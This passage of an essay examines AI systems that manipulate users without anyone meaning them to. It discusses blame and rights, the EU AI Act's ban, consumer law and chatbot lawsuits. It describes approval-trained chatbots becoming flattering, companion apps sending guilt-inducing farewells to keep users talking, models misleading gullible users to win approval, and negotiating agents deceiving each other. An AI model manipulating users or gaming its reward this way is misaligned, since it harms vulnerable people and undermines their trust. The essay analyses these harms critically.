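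### Unplanned manipulation and fault

An unplanned harm can still be somebody's fault. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't plan to hit a child and can't know which child might step into the road. If he hits one, he is to blame, because he could foresee that kind of accident and could easily have slowed down. Similarly, a company that trains a model on users' approval may not know that the model will learn to talk people out of booking flights, but can still be at fault for not checking what the model has learned.

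Developers can also foresee more than they once could. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system whose developers look for unwanted ways of earning reward before release, because other researchers have documented the harms of training for short-term engagement or agreement. A developer who skipped such checks in 2026 would have a weaker excuse than one who skipped them before that research existed.

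By its own account, OpenAI bears some blame for the flattering update. It knew about the general risk, had no test for it and released the model despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The fault seems fairly mild, since the company intended no harm and corrected the problem within days. Not everyone involved is equally to blame. An engineer whose own change had tested well may have done nothing wrong, and nobody would blame the users who gave flattering replies a thumbs up.

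The companies behind the companion apps are harder to excuse. If they knew about the farewell messages and kept them, the messages were no longer unplanned. If they didn't know, they had apparently done little testing of how their own chatbots respond to goodbyes. They would be blameless only if they had looked carefully and still missed the messages, which is hard to believe given how often De Freitas and colleagues found them.

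The same reasoning raises a doubt about the imagined company. Its engineers supposedly took every reasonable precaution, yet for months nobody noticed that most of the surviving farewells appealed to guilt, which reading 20 of them would have shown. We can still stipulate that the engineers are blameless to test a definition of manipulation, but it would be hard to call a real company blameless if it sent messages that so obviously appealed to guilt today.

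A real case in which nobody is to blame is more likely when the manipulation affects only a few people. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a developer who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model would behave well with everyone else, and its scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity would look normal. A careful developer could have released such a model in 2023 without being at fault. Since the experiment, developers have had reason to test their models with users who seem gullible or dependent.

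Even a company with a good excuse loses it once it learns what its system is doing. If it then keeps a message because it keeps users talking against their better judgement, the company has adopted the aim it previously lacked, and most aim accounts would then count it as a manipulator. OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly, because its model's flattery was obvious and embarrassing. A company whose chatbot promises "one more thing" is under less pressure, since the message keeps people talking and few of them seem to blame the app for it.

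## Whether a person can be wronged when nobody has done wrong

A company that doesn't yet know what its chatbot is doing may have a good excuse. The user who stayed up late reassuring the chatbot may still think that somebody owes her an apology. Whether she is right depends on whether she was wronged or only harmed, and a short argument suggests that the program only harmed her:

1. You are wronged only if someone fails to give you what they owed you.
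2. Only something that can have duties can owe anything to anyone.
3. A program or a market can't have duties.
4. So a program or a market may harm the people it influences, but it doesn't wrong them.

This conclusion implies that the program didn't wrong the user, but the engineers still might have. Nobody wronged her only if the engineers also gave her everything they owed her. Their precautions show only that they aren't to blame. A man who takes a stranger's coat by a reasonable mistake isn't to blame either, but he still has to return it.

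### What it means to owe someone something

The first step relies on an idea that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out in 1913. He noticed that lawyers used "right" for several different things, and he separated out the kind now called a *claim-right*. If Priya lends Sam £50, her claim to the money and his duty to repay it are a single relation described from two ends. In general:

*A has a claim against B that B do X if and only if B has a duty to A to do X.*

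Suppose Priya lends Sam £50. Sam owes the duty to repay it to Priya in particular. If he doesn't pay, his neighbours may disapprove, but only Priya can complain that he has failed her. If the wind had blown the £50 out of her hand instead, she would have lost just as much, but she would have no claim on anyone. In Hohfeld's scheme, a claim is always against someone who owes the corresponding duty.

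Fornaroli (2025) writes in *The Moral Magic Problem in Theories of Rights* that philosophers widely accept that every violation of a right wrongs the person who holds it, and finds this puzzling because many conventional rights protect trivial interests. The argument about the program depends on the converse, that nobody is wronged unless someone has failed in a duty to her. Hohfeld's scheme doesn't prove this, but if everyone had fulfilled their duties to the user, it is hard to see what her complaint would be.

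Failing in such a duty need not be wrong on balance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills a workman. People who think this permissible can still hold that the workman kept his right not to be killed, which would explain why many of them think that compensation is due. Philosophers often say that the bystander *infringed* the right, a word that leaves open whether the act was justified. So a person can have a complaint even though nobody acted wrongly on balance. But the bystander chose to divert the trolley, and it is harder to say whether anyone can infringe a right without choosing, or even doing, anything.

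### The falling man and the falling stone

Philosophers have argued about this in connection with self-defence. In an example from Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991), you are sunbathing on your deck when a villain pushes a man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning, which will send him past the deck to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks this is permissible, not just excusable. She thinks the same about blowing up a truck whose driver is trying to run you down, even if someone has drugged the driver into temporary madness. She suspects that "we overrate the role of fault in many areas of moral theory".

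She argues that you may kill the falling man because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the reasoning, he has no right to kill you, so he has a duty not to. If he lands on you and kills you, he fails in that duty, even though he is helpless and entirely innocent. Because he is about to violate your right, he has no right that you not kill him.

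Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, and several other philosophers object that this reasoning would also apply to a falling stone, which has no right to kill you. If lacking that right were enough to give the stone a duty not to kill you, it would violate your rights by killing you, which is absurd. Otsuka also argues that you may no more kill the falling man than an innocent bystander, because he is no more responsible for the danger.

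A defender of Thomson can restrict her view to moral agents. The inference from "has no right to kill" to "has a duty not to kill" holds only for things that can have duties, so it applies to the man but not to the stone. According to the encyclopedia entry, people can also fail in duties without exercising any agency. If I promise to meet you for lunch and forget, I have failed you, even if I had no control over forgetting. This reply is only partly convincing, because when people forget, we usually blame them on the grounds that they could have written the appointment down, whereas the falling man could have done nothing. Someone who thinks that duties must be able to guide conduct will say that he had no duty to fail in.

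The two sides largely agree about the program that selects the farewells. It is like the stone both on Otsuka's view, because it isn't responsible for anything, and on the restricted version of Thomson's view, because it isn't a moral agent. Only the unrestricted version would give the user a complaint against the program, and it would also allow complaints against stones.

Thomson and Otsuka disagree more about the engineers. If we extend Thomson's view from killing to misleading, the company infringes the user's right whenever it misleads her without a right to do so, however careful its staff were. Otsuka would ask whether the engineers were responsible for what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people are responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger, and the engineers were not aware of it.

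Philosophers dispute how aware of a risk people must be to be responsible for the threat they pose. Jeff McMahan compares a careful driver who loses control of her car with a man whose phone, unknown to him, will set off a terrorist's bomb. He thinks the driver is responsible for the threat she poses, though not to blame, because she knew that driving carries some risk, whereas the man had no reason to suspect anything. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia entry, is that this looks like a difference of degree, since a phone might always turn out to be rigged. Engineers who let a program choose farewells are more like the driver now that the danger has been documented, but were more like the man with the phone before then.

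Jonathan Quong draws a different conclusion about the driver. He thinks the overall benefits of careful driving justify the practice, so we have no right that other people refrain from it. On this view, a pedestrian she hits has terrible luck, but she hasn't violated his rights. A company could say the same about carefully automating its messages. The comparison is weak, however, because driving brings pedestrians ambulances and groceries, while a program that chooses farewells only by how long they keep people from leaving does little for those people.

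*Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* takes a position between Thomson's and Otsuka's. It defines an intrusion as any case in which someone doesn't satisfy the conditions that a right sets and the holder hasn't given permission. A baby who grabs a stranger's necklace intrudes on her property, but the act is neither just nor unjust, because it doesn't come from an autonomous choice. The stranger may surely still take her necklace back. Similarly, the user could insist that the messages stop without showing that anyone had treated her unjustly. But an intrusion requires someone who intrudes, and it is doubtful whether a program is "someone" even to the extent that a baby is.

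### Whether a machine could owe something

One could also challenge the claim that programs have no duties. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) consider brain implants that monitor a patient's neural activity and adjust their own stimulation without anyone approving each change. They imagine a woman with depression who agrees to an implant meant to act on her serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After some months of learning, the implant detects an approaching episode and stimulates her dopamine reward circuits instead. This averts the episode, but she becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

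The depressed woman had agreed to a device that adapts, but arguably not to what it did. Tesink and colleagues compare her to a patient who consents to the removal of an ovarian cyst. If the surgeon notices another problem that isn't life-threatening and operates on that too, the surgeon infringes the patient's rights over her body. The implant may likewise have infringed the woman's rights over her mind.

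It isn't obvious who would have committed the infringement. The designer wrote the learning algorithm but had less and less control as it learned. The doctor implanted the device but didn't choose the new stimulation, and may have heard about it only afterwards. The doctor could switch the device off, but being able to stop an infringement isn't the same as committing it, just as a nurse who could stop a surgeon from performing an unauthorised operation isn't performing it.

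That leaves the implant itself. Tesink and colleagues think that it could infringe the woman's rights only if it were a moral agent, because nobody's rights are infringed when lightning triggers an epileptic seizure, or when a cat urinates in a water tank and the person who drinks from it becomes delirious. It would also have to be a separate agent from the woman, because people don't normally hold rights against themselves.

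Many philosophers think that moral agents must be conscious and able to reason about morality. Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that the matter is unsettled, but assume for their paper Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's less demanding account. On that account, an agent is a system that acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts, and it is a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences, even if it cannot deserve blame. An infringement can then occur before anyone has settled who is responsible, and can give people a reason to halt the stimulation at once.

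The farewell program would probably be a moral agent on this account too. It chooses messages without anyone's approval, responds to users and changes with experience. But the stray cat that made somebody ill also acts by itself, responds to its surroundings and learns. Tesink and colleagues exclude the cat because a moral agent must be able to act according to moral rules. The program can't do that either, since it only compares numbers of minutes. They could add a condition from John Sullins, who thinks a moral agent must fill a social role that carries responsibilities to others. A medical implant arguably has such a role, unlike the cat. But people gave the implant its role, so the responsibilities may belong to them.

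The requirement of separateness matters more for implants than for chatbots, which are plainly distinct from their users. If the implant contributed so much to the woman's thoughts and actions that the two formed a single agent, its stimulation would not infringe her rights, just as a memory that came to her unbidden would not. Tesink and colleagues also consider a hybrid, in which the two sometimes act together and sometimes separately. Whether the implant infringed her rights would then depend on which they were doing at the time.

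Whether the implant is a separate agent also matters for the doctor, because someone can be complicit only in a wrong that another agent commits. If the implant is a separate agent, a doctor who knows what it is doing and leaves it on may be complicit. If it has become part of the patient, the doctor may be negligent but can't be complicit. It also follows that the patient would have the least protection against the implant when it had changed her the most. That would be hard to accept if her rights against the implant were all she had, which is a reason to ask what the people who supplied it owed her.

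### Which right the influence would infringe

In "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation" (introduction in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, 2023), Sophie Gibert rejects the common view that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. She defends a *Reductive View*, on which manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. On Gibert's view, if the company wronged its user, a duty not to manipulate the user would not explain why.

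Gibert relies on cases in which someone worsens another person's reasoning without seeming to do anything wrong. Parmer (2024) describes several in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will pay more for a tie afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks. Gibert contrasts these cases with the case of Molly, who wants to date Tom. She truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert thinks Molly acts wrongly because Tom has a right not to be misled.

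On this view, the user who stayed up late should ask whether anyone infringed her right not to be misled about a lonely friend. She could answer that even while philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an aim. But she would need to find someone who had a duty to her not to mislead her, because a right of this kind is a claim against somebody. An influence that infringes no other right would give its target no complaint. A tired parent who buys the sweets by the till has not been misled about anything, so Gibert would probably say that nobody has wronged him, even if the layout is manipulative.

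The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation raises two difficulties for Gibert. She has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and we need independent reasons to believe those rights exist. Parmer presses the second difficulty in the case of Molly and Tom. Gibert appeals to a right against being misled but denies that there is a right against being manipulated. Without a general theory of rights against interference, this looks ad hoc.

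Parmer also questions Gibert's examples. Gibert says that a negotiator who gets a hostage-taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity owes him no apology, which suggests that the manipulation wasn't wrong in any respect. Parmer replies that the police don't owe him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up normally violates their rights. He may have forfeited his protection against both manipulation and imprisonment. This answers the hostage case but not the saleswoman's, since her customer hasn't forfeited anything. For cases from work and games, Parmer argues that people disagree about whether the tactics are acceptable, and that where they are, the conventions of a competitive activity may make them so.

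Massimo Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, in a 2025 paper, "Manipulation and Practical Agency". NUS Law's abstract for a talk with the same title indicates where they differ. Renzo thinks manipulation contains elements of deception and coercion but can't be reduced to them, because it interferes in a distinctive way with how people exercise their agency. If so, a right not to be misled doesn't cover everything a manipulator does to his target, and there may be a separate right against manipulation itself. But that right wouldn't help the user, because on Renzo's account a manipulator interferes intentionally. Gibert's view gives her a better chance of a complaint, since a company can mislead people without meaning to.

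In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) defends a right that could help fill the gap in Gibert's theory. Most people accept that we have a right against interference with our bodies, and Douglas argues that we have a similar right over our minds. He bases this on intuitions about cases and on the idea that people own themselves. The right protects us against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for and against the alteration. Changing someone's brain without her consent is the most obvious infringement. Some psychological methods can infringe it too, such as subliminal images and loot boxes in computer games, which offer random prizes and condition players to keep opening them.

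The guilt-inducing farewell only partly fits this description. It gives the user an apparent reason to stay, and her guilt might be appropriate if someone were lonely. If the guilt disappears when she remembers that software doesn't get lonely, it was sensitive to reasons, and the message only misinformed her. If it persists although she knows better, the message comes closer to interfering with her mind in Douglas's sense, but half an hour of guilt may be too small a change to count. An app that sent affectionate messages at unpredictable moments to reward people for staying would be a clearer case, because it would work much like a loot box.

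A process that is insensitive to reasons doesn't require an agent, since lightning can set one off. But Douglas describes the right as protection against *actions*, and lightning doesn't act. Tesink and colleagues, who include Douglas, also list his right among those whose infringement typically presupposes a moral agent. As he presents it, the right therefore seems to hold only against agents. His description doesn't mention an aim, however, so a company that innocently runs a program that conditions its users could infringe their rights. The program by itself could not, unless it counts as an agent.

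### What remains of the complaint

Someone who accepts all this can describe unplanned manipulative influence in three ways. They give different answers to the four questions that people often run together in these disputes:

| Position | Is the influence manipulative? | Is it bad? | Is the target wronged? | Is anyone to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is bad but wrongs no one | Left open | Yes | No | Not for wronging her |
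| Someone who should have prevented it wronged her, but has an excuse | Left open | Usually | Yes | No |
| It is an injustice that no agent committed | Yes, on Klenk's account | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who says that the influence is bad but wrongs no one is mainly answering the question about badness. They need not be dismissing the problem, because we can object to things that leave nobody with a complaint. Suppose a government squanders a natural resource, and the resulting economic changes affect who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, people are poorer than their predecessors, but their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed under a better policy. Many philosophers think the government acted wrongly without wronging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich, who argue that someone can even become liable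 to defensive force by acting impermissibly, whether or not the act threatens anyone's rights.

This description fits the sweets by the till quite well. It fits the farewell less well, because it gives the user no more standing than her neighbour. Either of them could ask the company to change a harmful message, but neither could ask for an apology. That seems to leave something out, since the company sent the message to her and she lost sleep because of it.

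On the view that the company wronged the user but has an excuse, a person can be wronged even when nobody is to blame. This is easiest to accept in medicine. In the case of the nurse and the mislabelled vial, the patient didn't get the treatment the hospital owed him, and he can expect the hospital to tell him what happened and treat the effects. Similarly, the company could owe the user an explanation and a change to the message, though nobody there deserves blame.

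What a person should do can be judged relative to her evidence or relative to the facts. McMahan says that the careful driver acts permissibly relative to her evidence but impermissibly relative to the facts, since driving on this occasion will endanger someone's life. The engineers' choice to run the program could likewise be reasonable on their evidence and still deny the user something she was owed. This answers the objection that the engineers can't have been required to prevent something they couldn't foresee.

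So the dispute is mainly about whether the company owed the user careful work or a particular result. The company took reasonable care, so if that is all it owed her, nobody wronged her. But if it owed her messages that don't invent a lonely friend, it failed, however hard its engineers tried. There are good reasons to think it owed her that result. The company chose to address her in the voice of a friend, it profits when she stays, and it can read all the messages in advance, while she sees only the ones it sends her. But someone who finds Quong's view of driving plausible could reply that a duty to produce results is too demanding, because any honest mistake that misled a user would wrong her.

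Klenk explains manipulated behaviour by an injustice, so he needs to know whether a person can be wronged when nobody has done wrong before he can say whether the influence was manipulative. He could deny that every claim needs someone who already has the matching duty. Some philosophers think that rights come first and give rise to duties. For instance, an orphan in a village has a right to care, which is why the villagers must work out who will provide it. The right seems to exist before anyone knows whose duty it is.

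But suppose the orphan is alone on an island that nobody knows about. He suffers at least as much as he would in the village, yet it is hard to say that he has been wronged, unless someone left him there. The difference seems to be that the villagers together could have cared for him. If so, an injustice can occur without a particular culprit, but only if some person or group owed the victim something.

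In a market, the complaint would be against the people who could change its rules together. Parents whose children pester them for sweets could have a complaint against their town if it owed them shops that don't exploit their tiredness and could have passed a rule about what shops put beside the till. Most towns have probably never considered whether they owe anyone this.

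## Law and responsibility when nobody is at fault

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article's reference to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" seems to require an aim, but another part seems not to, because the techniques need only have the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.

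According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques in systems intended to change behaviour. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and inserted the words "or the effect" to extend the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads each phrase. The last column below applies that reading to the guilt-inducing farewells:

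| Phrase in Article 5(1)(a) | The Commission's reading | The farewells |
|---|---|---|
| "purposefully manipulative" techniques | Techniques that people designed to undermine free choice, or that "objectively aim" to | Probably covered |
| "deceptive techniques" | False or misleading information that aims to deceive people or has that effect | Probably covered, since the chatbot implies that it will be lonely |
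| "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour | The company's intention is enough but isn't necessary | Covered if the effect is strong enough |
| "appreciably impairing" an informed decision | A substantial loss of the ability to decide, not a minor one | Doubtful for one message |
| "significant harm", actual or reasonably likely | Serious harm to health, finances or other interests | Unlikely for one late night, more likely if the user becomes dependent |

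### "Purposefully" without anyone's purpose

The Commission says that the ban covers AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system might learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because people rate its manipulative answers highly. Only a system that learns in the second way clearly meets the selection condition. A model that learned guilt trips from novels may use them whether or not they work, so the Commission's reading is in this respect broader than the account Pepp and her co-authors defend.

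Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't define "incidental". While the Act was still in draft, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) suggested a way to do so in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They proposed looking for a systematic pattern in the system's behaviour, as opposed to something it did by chance. On a test they cite, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains from it.

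The farewell program arguably passes this test for keeping users online. It has other wordings available, records how long people stay, predicts which wording will keep them longest, and selects for longer stays. But it fails the test for making users feel guilty, because it can't recognise guilt. Whether it is purposefully manipulative therefore depends on how we describe its behaviour. The first guilt-inducing farewells were random variants, so they would count as incidental either way.

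A court could also read the article more narrowly than the Commission does, applying "purposefully" to the technique and "effect" only to what the technique does to people's behaviour. Somebody would then have to choose to use guilt, but would not have to expect it to distort anyone's decision. This reading keeps "purposefully" from being redundant, and the Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. But the words "or the effect" would then add very little, since a company that deliberately uses a manipulative technique nearly always hopes to change what people do. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still adopt the narrower reading.

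### Precautions and serious harm

The Commission doesn't require intent, but it does consider how careful the company was. *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble states that a company need not have intended significant harm, but that authorities may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company couldn't control or reasonably foresee. The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in her own life. This exception wouldn't help the company in the case of the farewells, because its own program selected them.

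The company's precautions could help it more. When authorities decide whether significant harm was reasonably likely, the Commission wants them to consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies even if the company never intended this, but the Commission notes that the company had failed to take appropriate preventive measures.

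As the Commission reads it, Article 5(1)(a) works much like a rule against negligence. Authorities don't have to show that anyone intended to manipulate people, but liability still largely depends on fault. A company that took every reasonable precaution probably hasn't broken the ban, even if its system seriously harmed someone.

The requirement of significant harm excludes many more cases. The Commission says brief and reversible effects may not be significant unless they happen often. It contrasts these with the effects of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. It also considers how many people a system affects, but says the effect on each person must be significant. A message that made five million voters very slightly more likely to support a candidate might therefore escape the ban, although Benn and Lazar think such messages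 are dangerous mainly because of their combined effect.

Changes to the Act in 2026 left this ban in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, confirms that the regulation did not suspend or defer the existing prohibitions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a further prohibition, on apps that generate fake nude images of people, took effect on 2 December.

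Enforcement has barely begun. In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a separate matter, a dispute about incidents at AI laboratories. No authority appears to have published a decision that applies Article 5(1)(a), so it is still unclear how much a company's precautions will protect it.

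### Other rules about effects

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. A platform can breach it without intending to manipulate anyone or causing significant harm. But the article covers only online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a proposal that would close this gap. The draft law, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would bar all businesses from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers".

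The draft would also make it easier to say what the user who stays up late has lost. Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft makes clear these include decisions to continue using a service. A message that misleads someone into staying in a conversation could then be unlawful even if she spends no money.

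Under another proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, companies with chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that no single message may look harmful, because dependency builds up over weeks or months. He suggests that ordinary attachment may start to become dependency when, for example, a chatbot gets upset that a child is leaving. He also notes that training can produce such behaviour, although the proposal doesn't expressly mention training. As worded, the proposal would make a company responsible for avoiding the behaviour whether or not anyone had designed it.

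California's privacy law defines a "dark pattern" as an interface that substantially undermines users' autonomy or choice. Under the state's regulations, a business's intention is relevant but not decisive. An interface may still be a dark pattern if the business didn't intend the effect but knows about it and doesn't correct it, and deliberate ignorance also counts against the business. These rules mainly concern consent and privacy choices, so they wouldn't apply to most farewells.

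The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission, which enforces the Act, can order a company to stop such a practice without proving that anyone meant to mislead. But to obtain civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, it must show that the company knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that it was breaking the rule. The standard for deception doesn't cover every kind of manipulation. If most reasonable users know that software can't be lonely, a farewell message that makes them feel guilty may not mislead them in the legal sense.

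### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

All these rules make intent less important. Gervais and Nay take nearly the opposite approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They would keep intent as a legal requirement but let courts treat some conduct by AI systems as intentional, without supposing that the systems have minds.

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never simply described what someone was thinking. In an American case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although corporations have no minds. They conclude that intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts can adapt it to new purposes.

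They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chooses its own methods;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when something blocks it;
- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour;
- whether its users are vulnerable or the setting is risky.

Whether a system's conduct counts as intentional could depend on the area of law. It might count as intentional when an injured person seeks compensation but not when a prosecutor brings criminal charges. In either case, responsibility would belong to the people and companies behind the system, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does at work.

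The farewell program meets most of the factors. It chooses the messages itself, switches to other wordings if users stop responding to guilt, and speaks to lonely people in the voice of a friend. Gervais and Nay say that if a company programs a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot does so by exploiting their emotional weaknesses, the harm results from the design goal being achieved, not from an accident.

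Serving someone's goal doesn't mean they intended the way it was done. If a passenger asks a taxi driver to hurry and he runs a red light, he has served her goal, but she didn't intend him to break the law. She might still share the responsibility if she knew how he drove. Likewise, the company intended longer conversations but didn't intend to make users feel guilty, and its responsibility for the guilt depends on what it could have foreseen. Gervais and Nay make this point when they discuss recklessness. In their experiments, AI agents kept pursuing their objective in all 50 trials that presented a series of obstacles, and negotiating agents sometimes deceived each other. They argue that companies that know of such evidence can't easily claim to be surprised by similar behaviour.

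The factor about explanation is also odd. If nobody can explain why a program sent a message, that is a good reason to make the company prove that it took care, since the company is better able to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the message had a purpose. The farewell program, with its simple record of wordings and minutes, would score lower on this factor than a program nobody understood, even though its record shows more clearly why the messages spread.

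A legal fiction may be useful even if it isn't accurate. Many existing laws require intent, and courts can't wait for legislators to rewrite all of them. Gervais and Nay also worry that if the law ignores what an AI system does, everyone involved will excuse themselves by pointing to its autonomy. But where legislators can write a new rule, it seems better to name the effects they want to prevent. A finding that a company "intentionally" made people feel guilty would imply that someone schemed even more strongly than the word "manipulative" does.

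### What the lawsuits allege

In lawsuits against chatbot companies, the same events can support different kinds of accusation. *Garcia v. Character.AI* followed the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. The complaint, as Gervais and Nay summarise it, alleged that the chatbot encouraged long conversations and failed to direct him to help when he spoke of suicide. The claims included negligence, product liability and wrongful death. The complaint mainly accused the companies of releasing a product whose foreseeable behaviour endangered vulnerable users, rather than accusing the chatbot of intending harm.

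Negligence and product liability require different proof. To win on negligence, the family would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the company had been. (A wrongful death claim lets relatives sue over a death, but it rests on some other wrong, such as negligence.)

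In practice, the difference can be smaller than it sounds. Under an influential American definition, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. A court applying this definition asks much the same questions as it would when deciding whether the designer was careful. Some states also let a claimant prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which depends less on what the company could have known.

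Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a neutral tool and that the conversations were protected speech, but in 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case on these grounds. At that stage, a court asks only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether they were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

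Other suits allege wrongdoing by the company as well as a defect in its product. The parents of a 16-year-old boy filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025, pleading strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings, and, separately, negligence. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI denies responsibility for their son's death. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under consumer protection law, accusing the company of putting profit ahead of children's safety.

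Lawyers have good reason to make several claims at once. Proof that a company deliberately removed a safeguard could persuade a jury to award far more money, but the evidence may exist only in the company's internal messages. A claim that the product was defective can succeed without that evidence. In the imagined case, where the engineers took every reasonable precaution, the defect claim is the only one of these with much chance of success, and the user would still need to have suffered something more serious than staying up late.

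### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn would create a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions for blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
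2. The makers and users of a machine that learns as it operates can't always predict its behaviour.
3. The machine can't be responsible for what it does.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what the machine does.

Matthias thought that society would have to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the gap.

Many philosophers reply that most of these gaps are only apparent. The first step sets too high a standard, because people can be responsible for taking a risk, such as speeding past a school, without being able to predict exactly what will go wrong. People at a company need only predict that a program which rewards long conversations may prolong them in unpleasant ways, not that it will choose a particular sentence about loneliness. Gervais and Nay add that companies can test their systems under difficult conditions, and that the law sometimes treats people who avoid finding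 something out as if they had known it.

Sometimes the fault is hard to find because many people share it. One engineer chooses the measure of success, another sets up the tests, and a manager decides on the release date. Each may have made only a small mistake, but each still bears a small share of the blame. OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o looks like an example.

Harms that are nobody's fault existed long before learning machines. A drug can pass every reasonable test and still injure a few patients through a side effect that nobody could have predicted. We call this a tragedy, and it isn't obvious why a similar accident with a chatbot should leave a special gap in responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that blame is only one of several ways to hold people responsible. For example, we can also ask someone to explain what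 happened or to change what she does.

This reply works for most real cases of manipulative AI, where somebody could have tested the system or read its messages. It doesn't cover cases such as a model that misleads only the few users who seem gullible and was released before anyone knew to look for this. The comparison with a drug is imperfect here, because people don't buy a drug for its side effect, while the model learned to mislead those users because misleading them earned approval. A company may even have made money from it. That doesn't show that anybody is to blame, but it helps explain why "it was an accident" seems an inadequate answer, and why people look for something else the company should do.

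### Compensation without fault

The law already requires some people to pay for harm that wasn't their fault. In American law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper locked the cage carefully. Gervais and Nay point out that courts reached this result without deciding anything about the animal's mind. For AI systems, Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds, or liability for the whole enterprise that profits from the system.

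Liability without fault can also make companies more careful when victims can't easily prove what went wrong. Suppose a company sends 10 million messages a month, and one in 100,000 contributes to a harm that costs the victim €5,000. That is 100 harms, or €500,000, a month. An extra check costing €200,000 a month would prevent half of them, saving victims €250,000, so it is worth making. But if victims have to prove that a reasonable company would have made the check, and can't get the records to prove it, the company saves money by leaving it out. If the company has to pay for the harms whether or not it was at fault, it saves €50,000 a month by making the check.

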